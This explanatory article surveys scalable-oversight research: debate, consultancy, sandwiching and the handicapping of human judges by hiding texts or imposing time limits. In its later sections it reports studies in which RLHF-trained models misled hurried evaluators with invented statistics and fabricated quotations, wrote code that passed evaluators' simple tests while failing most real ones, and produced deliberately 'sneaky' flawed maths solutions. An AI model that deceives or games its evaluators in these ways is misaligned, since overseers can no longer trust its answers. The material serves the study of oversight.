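# Artificial capability gaps between human overseers and AI models

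## Why experiments weaken the judge

In research on AI oversight, a capability gap is the difference between what a model knows or can work out on a task and what its overseer can. The overseer, or judge, may be a human or a weaker model. Researchers often create such a gap on purpose. For example, they let a model read a story but withhold it from the person judging the model's answers, or they give that person five minutes for work that needs thirty. They then test whether some procedure helps the person judge correctly despite the gap.

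This trouble comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping an assistant's behavior, people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever they rated highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works well only while the raters can tell good behavior from bad. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, and no rater could reliably tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

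*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had earlier sorted tasks by how much they require of the human supervisor. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling a picture. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. In a third group, answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice even when looking at the answer. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems on this third group of tasks.

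Showing that a proposed solution works requires scoring the judge against known correct answers, or ground truth. But if the answers are known, somebody can usually do the task, and that person could oversee the model without any new procedure. If nobody can do the task, there is usually nothing to score the judge against. Go is an exception because the rules settle who won, so a novice can score a program that no human can beat. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, set such cases aside because a win-or-loss signal is enough to train the program, so nobody has to judge anything beyond their ability. Cotra was more interested in "fuzzy" tasks like health advice, which no simple algorithm can grade.

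Cotra proposed sandwiching to get around this difficulty. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and the less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. Cotra suggested having people who cannot program oversee a coding model, or people who speak only English oversee translation from French. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experts only grade the final result, because the overseers of a superhuman system could not get expert help along the way. Bowman and colleagues simplified the scheme by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of live experts.

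Sandwiching as Cotra described it relies on differences that already exist between people. The experimenter must find a task on which the available model is strong enough and the people weak enough, and a new model can make that task unsuitable. It is often easier to build the gap. One reader who commented on Cotra's post proposed taking people who could solve the task and giving them too little time, or keeping some relevant facts from them. With a constructed gap like this, experimenters can remove the handicap to see how the same sort of judge does without it. They can also adjust the size of the gap, which affects how often oversight succeeds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) summarizes a study of four oversight games, which found that oversight succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

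### Debate, consultancy and the scoring of help

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a judge, who picks the winner. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose the question is where to go on vacation and one agent proposes Bali. The other objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can follow the point once an agent raises it.

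In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, and training a debater to play optimally would favor honesty.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions before accepting or rejecting the case. Usually, half of the assigned answers are wrong, so a judge who believed every adviser would be right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, in which a rater hears from one model and nobody contradicts it. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes, so a trusting judge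 does exactly as well as the adviser.

Reading the results takes two reference points. The floor is the judge's accuracy with the handicap and without help. The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge without the handicap, or of an expert. The share of the gap recovered is then

share recovered = (accuracy with help − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues defined this ratio for a related purpose and called it "performance gap recovered". They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, then measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. For a judge, a ratio of 0 means that the help had no effect, and a ratio of 1 means that it restored all the accuracy the judge lost to the handicap.

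In a hypothetical experiment, judges who may not read a story answer 50 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and judges who have read it answer 90 correctly. The judges without the story get 74 right after following a debate. The share of the gap recovered is (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 24/40, or 0.6.

If the questions are easy to guess, the floor might be 84 and the ceiling 88. A debate that raises the judges' accuracy to 86 then recovers half the gap, but two more correct answers would have made that share 1, and two fewer would have made it 0. In the first case, the same two answers would have shifted the share by only 0.05. An error of *e* in the helped accuracy becomes an error of *e* / (ceiling − floor) in the share, and on 100 questions chance alone typically shifts an accuracy in this range by about four points. The floor and ceiling are also estimates, with their own errors.

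*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a pair of models of nearly equal size. On a set of school mathematics problems, the floor was 0.116 and the ceiling 0.126, so one extra correct answer in a hundred separates total failure from total success. On a test of common sense, the weak model scored 0.894, above the supposed ceiling of 0.891, so the ratio is meaningless. One practical reason to handicap a judge is that it lowers the floor and makes room for an effect to show.

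### A dataset and six handicaps

Many of these experiments use the same reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 four-option questions on 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and they average 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that a hurried reader would miss. To find such questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. The questions that most of them got wrong form a hard subset of 3,360, about half the total. Readers without a time limit, voting in groups of three, agreed with the answer key on 93.5 percent of a sample of questions and on 89.1 percent of the hard questions in that sample.

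Pang and colleagues built QuALITY to test models, and the best one they tried in 2021 scored 55.4 percent. Oversight researchers have since used it more for its convenience than for its difficulty. Carro and colleagues observe that the reading task is not especially complex but is well suited to simulating a capability gap. An experimenter can make the same person a worse or better judge by withholding the story, showing it for a few minutes or providing all of it. Even without the story, a judge is not wholly ignorant. A model that saw only the questions and answer options got 43.3 percent right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, so experimenters need to measure how well judges do without the story rather than assume they are guessing.

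Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, on stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants averaged 48.6 percent alone and 76.8 percent when they could question an assistant with access to the story, recovering 0.63 of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the 93.5 percent ceiling. However, that ceiling comes from pooling readers' answers by vote. Pooling the participants' answers by vote too gives 50.0 percent alone and 86.0 percent with the assistant, which raises the share recovered to 0.83. The assistant alone reached 66.9 percent at best, so a participant who merely copied its answers would have recovered about 0.41 of the gap without any oversight.

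The averages leave out a fifth participant, who scored 89 percent unaided within the five minutes. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person, apparently a gifted speed-reader, because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. The exclusion is defensible, but it removes the sort of participant whom the assistant would have helped least. The same time limit may handicap some readers far more than others.

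Time is one of six levers that experimenters pull:

- They restrict what the judge may see, typically by hiding a text that the debaters have read, an arrangement in which debate has tended to do well.
- They set a clock, so that a judge who could have understood everything has to skim.
- They choose judges for what they do not know, and put specialist claims before lay people.
- They take away calculators, code or web search while the model keeps them.
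- They let a model do the judging and pick one weaker than the model it judges, which is fast and spares them the hiring of people.
- They train a secret into a model, so that the overseer has nowhere to look it up.

Carro and colleagues call every existing set-up, including their own, an imperfect proxy for people overseeing a superhuman system. Some set-ups resemble that situation more closely than others.

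### A digit seen through six pixels

The first experiment of this kind had no human judge and no language. Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks and could not argue seriously in words, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and much of the later work has done the same.

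The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black. The judge was a small image classifier trained in advance to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Its baseline accuracy was 59.4 percent with six random pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

In the debate, two agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Each declared its digit at the start, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six pixels in one version or four in the other. The agent whose digit the judge rated more likely from those pixels won. Irving and colleagues used a search program to choose the moves instead of training the agents. For each move, the program ran 10,000 simulated continuations and used the judge to determine how they would end. The honest agent won on 88.9 percent of the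 images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. A good classifier that sees the entire digit hardly ever errs, so if the ceiling is taken to be 100 percent, debate recovered a little over 70 percent of the gap in both versions.

The debate judge weighs two digits while the unaided judge had to choose among ten, which seems to favor debate. To offset this, Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for every image and credited the liar if any of them succeeded. They also ran a harsher version in which the liar did not have to declare a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. In that version, the honest agent won 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Requiring the liar to commit to one digit therefore accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. Moving second is also an advantage.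 When the honest agent moved first with four pixels and the liar did not have to commit, the honest agent won 51.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

The form of the handicap affected which lies succeeded. Agents could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest agent could not refute an "8" by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have ink. Successful lies therefore clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules also prevented agents from inventing pixels, although a liar could still select misleading ones. Irving and colleagues regard some guarantee of this kind as essential, because nobody can usefully debate the result of a hidden coin flip.

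Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, a website where two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a human judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. In informal play, the liar usually lost. For example, an honest debater could claim that a certain spot was the cat's green eye. The liar then had to explain the green as grass, and explain why there was no grass above or below it, until the two disagreed about a single pixel that the honest debater could reveal. Irving and colleagues left formal trials with human judges to later work.

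## Judges given ninety seconds with a long story

Irving and colleagues had suggested studying debates between people in which the experts have much more time than the judge. In 2022, a New York University group led by Bowman ran such debates with stories from QuALITY. Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that reading time stood in for expertise. A story of about 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes to read, so a debater who has read it is an expert compared with a judge who has had a minute or two with it.

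Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers as debaters for the first experiment in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers or that careful readers had rated the most tempting. A writer read the story and defended one of the two answers in at most 500 characters, adding one to three quotations, or snippets, of up to 250 characters each. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong.

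One question asks how Si, a space pilot, showed humility. The correct answer is that he did not expect anyone in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and its writer quoted a line in which Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible". The line is in the story, so a judge who looks it up still has to decide whether it shows humility.

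The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a 90-second timer and saw the story alone, the story with snippets, or the story with snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. When the timer ran out, the material disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. Three people judged each question, and workers rotated through the conditions without seeing the same question twice.

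Snippets improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with snippets, and 71.7 percent with snippets and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. Bowman reports that readers without a time limit are right about 90 percent of the time. That figure comes from questions with four options, and two options should be no harder, so the snippets closed at most about a quarter of the gap between judges with only the story and readers with unlimited time. With the arguments added, that share fell to about a sixth.

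Snippets are already part of a debate, though, because opposing writers picked them to support opposing answers, much as the agents in the pixel game revealed parts of a digit. The arguments written around them did not help. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who reported reading the snippets did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. Judges also leaned slightly toward the answer with the longer argument, although correct arguments were no longer than incorrect ones.

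### Counter-arguments and a longer limit

The two writers in each pair worked independently, so neither exposed the flaws in the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. In one story, an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The correct answer is that it is taking them to its master, and the wrong one is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. The writer for the wrong answer noted that the ship speaks of "masters" in the plural and that bounty hunters typically want their captives intact. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

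This time the researchers recruited 32 judges and kept the half who did better in a pilot. They set a limit of five minutes per judgment, based on those judges' pilot times. Three quarters of first judgments, made from the arguments or snippets without the story, had taken 101 seconds or less. Three quarters of final judgments, made with the story available, had taken 195 seconds or less. Together these times come to 296 seconds, or about five minutes. In the main experiment, judges answered once after the opening material and again after the rebuttals, on a slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. The same judges worked with and without the arguments, and they always had the snippets.

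On the first judgment, 74.8 percent of responses were right without arguments and 72.8 percent with them. The rebuttals hardly changed this. Bonuses at first made it worthwhile to answer when at least 60 percent sure. The judges turned out to be overconfident, so the researchers raised that threshold to 75 percent. The second judgments came out as follows:

| Bonus scheme and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
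|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Answer if 60% sure, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Answer if 75% sure, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer if 75% sure, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Bad writing is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers read four of the stories in full and graded the arguments and rebuttals out of ten. Every category averaged above seven, and those for the correct answer scored slightly higher. Bowman had also hoped to learn whether debate "tends to fail gracefully", meaning that every outcome is either correct or a draw. Even under the stricter scheme, about 13 percent of answers were wrong, with or without arguments.

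### Whether the clock made the gap

A time limit restricts a judge only if the judge would otherwise have kept working. If the judge would stop before the limit, a slightly longer limit changes nothing, and the judge's decision to stop holds accuracy down.

The 90-second limit did not seem to constrain most judges. The median judge finished in 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. In pilots with a different group of judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. The pilots are only a rough test, because no round compared 60 seconds directly with 120. One round compared 60 with 90, and the next compared 90 with 120. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that even 120 seconds might be too short, and that judges given 120 seconds may have rushed just as much as those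 given 60.

The judges had a financial reason to stop early. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer, which Parrish and colleagues intended to deter guessing. A judge who is right 65 percent of the time earns an average of $0.41 per question, or $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds per question and $24.60 at 60 seconds. To match the higher hourly rate, a judge taking 90 seconds would have to earn more than $0.61 per question, but even a judge who is always right earns only $0.55. As long as more questions were waiting, a judge who cared only about hourly pay should not have spent the extra 30 seconds, even for perfect accuracy.

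About one task in ten was an attention check. In the conditions with snippets, for example, the wrong answer came with material from an unrelated question. The 6.2 percent of workers who failed too many checks lost access to the task. The checks would catch someone clicking at random, but they were meant to be easy within the time limit, so a judge who skimmed could pass.

Without a time limit, a judge paid at this rate who read for 20 minutes to answer one question would have earned at most $1.65 an hour. Pang and colleagues paid their untimed readers $6.50 per story and up to $0.50 for each of 20 questions about it, so one careful reading served all 20. The difference between about 70 percent accuracy in 90 seconds and about 90 percent without a limit therefore reflects pay as well as time. Bowman and colleagues paid their participants by the hour and gave no bonus for correct answers,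 which removed the reward for finishing early. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people using AI systems in everyday life make similar choices, checking the output more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task.

Still, giving judges 20 minutes may improve their accuracy a great deal, even if adding a few seconds to a 90-second limit does not. At the reading pace Bowman assumes, a judge gets through about 375 words in 90 seconds and 500 in two minutes, which is a tenth of the story. The extra half minute allows a little more skimming, but the questions often depend on how distant parts of the story fit together. Accuracy could stay flat for several minutes and improve only once a judge has time to read the whole text. In that case, the pilots would have tested only time limits too short to show the improvement.

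The time limit may also have changed how judges read. In the untimed part of the pilot for the two-turn study, the judges who went on to the main task spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening snippets, with or without arguments, before they saw any of the story. The Mechanical Turk judges who had snippets, arguments and the story spent a median of 57 seconds on all three. At full length, two arguments and six snippets come to 2,500 characters, or more than 400 words, so many judges must have skimmed or skipped much of the debate.

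### Readings of the null result

Bowman saw the single-turn result as only very slight evidence that debate is hard to use in practice. Bowman wrote that a judge would have to be extremely careful to evaluate a single exchange, and the time limit did not allow that. After the two-turn study also failed, Bowman still had hopes for debate in general, but no longer for these reading questions with so little time and discussion.

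Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the original debate proposal, replied to Bowman's post that the dataset was well suited to testing more sophisticated forms of debate. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. He thought that if they could not, that would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning. The two-turn study was a weak test of this prediction because a new writer rebutted somebody else's argument, nobody answered the rebuttal, and the judge could not ask questions. But one more turn may not add much by itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

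Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments with Christiano, doubted that debate would work robustly on questions about long texts. Human debaters often don't know why they believe a story implies something. Their impression comes from expectations about such stories and from style and word choice, and they can't necessarily say which words produced it. Giving the judge more time would not make those reasons easier to express. The evidence may also be spread across ten quotations that each weakly support an answer. An honest debater then has to estimate how much each one adds and persuade the judge that they don't merely repeat one another. Barnes guessed that the single-turn debates had failed for a simpler reason, their lack of depth. But in their two-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues found a class of questions, such as those about a story's mood, on which both answers were somewhat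 defensible.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, blamed how the gap was created. A judge with the whole story on the screen may learn as much by skimming it as from the debaters, and so largely ignore them. The results fit this explanation. Judges given 90 seconds or less with the story alone already scored some 18 points above guessing, and the snippets added about five more. In their own debates, Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges altogether, and debate did help. Instead of limiting time, they deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round, so every judge had to decide whether more information was worth the deduction.

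### Time as the judge's scarce resource

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that human time is typically among the most expensive resources in oversight. They measure a debate by how many bits (zeros or ones) the judge must inspect, in the input or in the debaters' statements, to reach the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

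Suppose that an answer is the output of a calculation with *s* simple logical steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. If her final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then reads Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. The total is

bits inspected = log₂ *s* + 3

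For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. If Alice made no mistake, any step Bob picks will check out.

The judge must also read a minimum of log₂ *n* bits if the answer may depend on any of *n* bits of input. Each bit read can lead the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *q* bits can reach at most 2^*q* places, and this must be at least *n*. For a million bits of input, the minimum is about 20.

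Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20 queries" as the practical figure for an input of this size, however hard the problem. Strictly, 20 is the minimum. The guaranteed maximum depends on how many steps it takes to check the debate, so a check of *n*² steps could require 43 queries. Both numbers are far smaller than a million. Related work also counts human judgments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters learn to predict what a human would answer, so training needs real human judgments only when the judge asks for one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to settle problems with few appeals to human judgment.

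If debate works this way, a short time limit is a reasonable test of it, because a judge who still needs to read the whole story has gained little from the debaters. But the theory predicts a quick verdict only after the debaters have narrowed their dispute to one small step, and the New York debates stopped long before that. The debaters could have narrowed the dispute about the alien ship to whether the words "bounty hunters" appear in the story, which a judge can check with a text search. Instead, judges received two arguments, two rebuttals and a set of quotations, and had to find the decisive point themselves. The proofs also assume debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who checks each step without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

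Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, gives a practical reason to study hurried judges. A person could eventually understand almost any action an AI system takes, but there will be too many actions to investigate each one for that long. Overseers therefore need methods that give better judgments for the same amount of human time. Reviewers checking a coding agent's changes face this problem, as do reviewers in other fields. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on each case when they review requests to rule against somebody who has not responded to a lawsuit. Its experiment allowed inexperienced participants ten minutes, and the website marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. Running out of time therefore led to approval, whereas in the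 single-turn debate study it counted as a wrong answer.

### What more time would not supply

A time limit leaves the judge less time to think as well as less time to read, whereas hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes. The effect also depends on which activity the experimenter times. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made a decision, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their minds. Less time before the initial decision did not consistently make them rely more on the advice, but less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. In the New York studies, a single timer covered the story and the arguments, so the more time judges spent on the arguments, the less they had to read the story.

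The more serious objection is that a hurried reader lacks only time. Any educated adult can understand the stories, and most judges who chose wrongly after a minute would probably have chosen correctly after another twenty. A person facing a superhuman argument might never be able to tell whether it is right. Irving and colleagues worried that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. For example, a debater may need probability theory to combine several weak pieces of evidence correctly, and must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible. Cross-examination does not remove the difficulty, because the judge still has to recognize that the step Bob points to is wrong.

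Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to check even with an AI project's entire budget, and for those it doesn't matter whether the overseer lacks time or ability. But Shlegeris attributes much of the danger to early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape the few minutes of review that a typical action receives, but implausible that it would escape a review that used the whole budget.

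## Models trained to satisfy hurried evaluators

In the New York reading studies, people wrote the arguments in advance, so a judge's mistakes had no effect on later arguments and the gap stayed fixed. When a model is trained against a handicapped judge, the judge's mistakes do affect later answers, because training strengthens whatever the judge rates highly. If hurried people tend to accept wrong answers that come with statistics, the model will produce more wrong answers with statistics. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive and doesn't know about the time limit.

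Suppose that a share *c* of a model's answers is correct, and that evaluators accept a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If half of a model's answers are correct and evaluators accept 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, approval is 60 percent. Approval rises to 70 percent if the share of correct answers grows to 75 percent, but also if the model's accuracy stays the same and evaluators start accepting 60 percent of its wrong answers. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell these cases apart. In the second case, the evaluators' accuracy has fallen from 70 to 60 percent, so a measurement of how well they judged the original model would no longer apply.

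### Rising approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the second case in two tasks. The first used QuALITY questions with two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose an answer and argued for it. With the story on the screen, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic coding exercises. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests in the dataset, an average of 34 per problem.

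People are too slow to score every answer during training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes as reward signals. For the reading task, they trained two reward models, which predict human ratings. They trained one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, compared with 0.49 with true correctness. Two human evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.63.

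The researchers then compared each model before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, while approval and the evaluators' mistakes both increased:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
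| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the second reading reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. Some of their errors reflect caution, because evaluators stated their confidence and Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. The study also has no baseline, since nobody judged the questions without a model's argument. Parrish and colleagues' judges were right 68 percent of the time on hard questions, with only the story and half as much time as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were right 57 to 59 percent of the time even before the model was trained. The questions and scoring differ between the studies, but seeing a single argument that was wrong about half the time may have made evaluators less accurate than seeing none.

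The evaluators' comments indicate how the trained models persuaded them. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning, while the trained model defended it with invented statistics presented as quotations. An evaluator wrote that the trained model's "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The original model also sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, which revealed to evaluators that it was wrong. The trained model did this less.

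The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program tested it instead, and the model had learned to pass simple tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test.

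### Separating the time limit from the reward

The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain why evaluators got worse. The evaluators also put no less effort into judging the trained model. Wen and colleagues' readers, unlike the Mechanical Turk judges, used all the time they had with both models. The programmers spent an average of 540 out of a possible 600 seconds on the original model's programs and 558 on the trained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

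A control experiment by Wen and colleagues indicates that most of the damage came from what training rewarded. They trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded the model for improving them, and many evaluators chose "not sure". In programming, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

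The time limit may still have mattered indirectly, especially in programming. The programming reward imitated people who write two or three simple tests. With an hour per program, they might have written more demanding tests, and a reward that imitated them would have been harder to satisfy with faulty code. This explanation doesn't work for the reading task, where neither reward came from people with a three-minute limit. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

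To measure the effect of the time limit, researchers would need both hurried and unhurried evaluators to judge answers from the original and the trained model. If unhurried evaluators caught the trained model's errors as often as the original model's, the trained model's advantage would depend on haste. If they caught them less often, the trained model would be exploiting weaknesses in evaluators that extra time does not fix. Wen and colleagues tested only hurried evaluators, and they acknowledge that they did not study more or less capable ones.

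### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not tell whether an answer was right or a quotation was real. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the story, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent lacked the information needed to answer the question. Because the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize one, training could reward little besides plausible argument. In their reruns of the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or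 B, about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose above 70 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original set-up. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, correctness fell back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the base model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original pattern.

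In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the story to simulate people who cannot check a long text in the time they have. They added that training software commonly truncates long inputs. Their paper did not explain either choice. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but also from those of the model in training, which did receive part of the story.

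Hiding a text from a judge differs from limiting the judge's time, but this defense treats them as equivalent. A person with the story and three minutes can search for a suspicious quotation and may find that it isn't there, but a reward model without the story can never check. Training against that reward model therefore gives a model no incentive to avoid inventing quotations. Earlier experiments that hid the story from judges usually gave them some protection, such as an opponent who could object or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reading models in this study were trained against a judge with a more severe handicap than the people who later evaluated them.

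Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and their critique does not affect the finding that people who had the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they undermine the claim that a standard training procedure produced the effect, at least in reading. The programming result is more robust, though it rests on only ten evaluators. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

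Evidence from models trained for general use suggests a smaller effect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two publicly released models through the stages of their training. Three other models rated each answer, first without its explanation and then with it. Before one of the released models, Tulu 3.1, had preference training, its explanations led the raters to reject 71.7 percent of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they had initially accepted. After preference training, the figure was 60.2 percent. Preference training teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers that raters prefer, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it made the wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to their errors.

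The raters were models, though, and they agreed only moderately with the 19 students in a check on competition problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one.

### School mathematics in 45 seconds

Training can also make answers easier for hurried people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training went on.

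This training did not reward persuasion, so a model can become harder to oversee without any pressure to mislead. This fits the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding only correctness left the reading model's explanations unconvincing. The 45-second limit probably made the problem look worse, because some contractors may have run out of time on long solutions they could have followed.

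To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the solver, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier was a stand-in for people, and in the main experiments it had about a thousandth of the solver's computing power. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned from solutions of known correctness to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
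2. The solver then trained in two roles. In the helpful role it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.
3. A fresh verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, and the solver started again against it.

The early sneaky solutions were crude. One answered a problem about lemonade sales by speculating about the seller's relatives. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and based the cost on four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution looks orderly, and a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the error.

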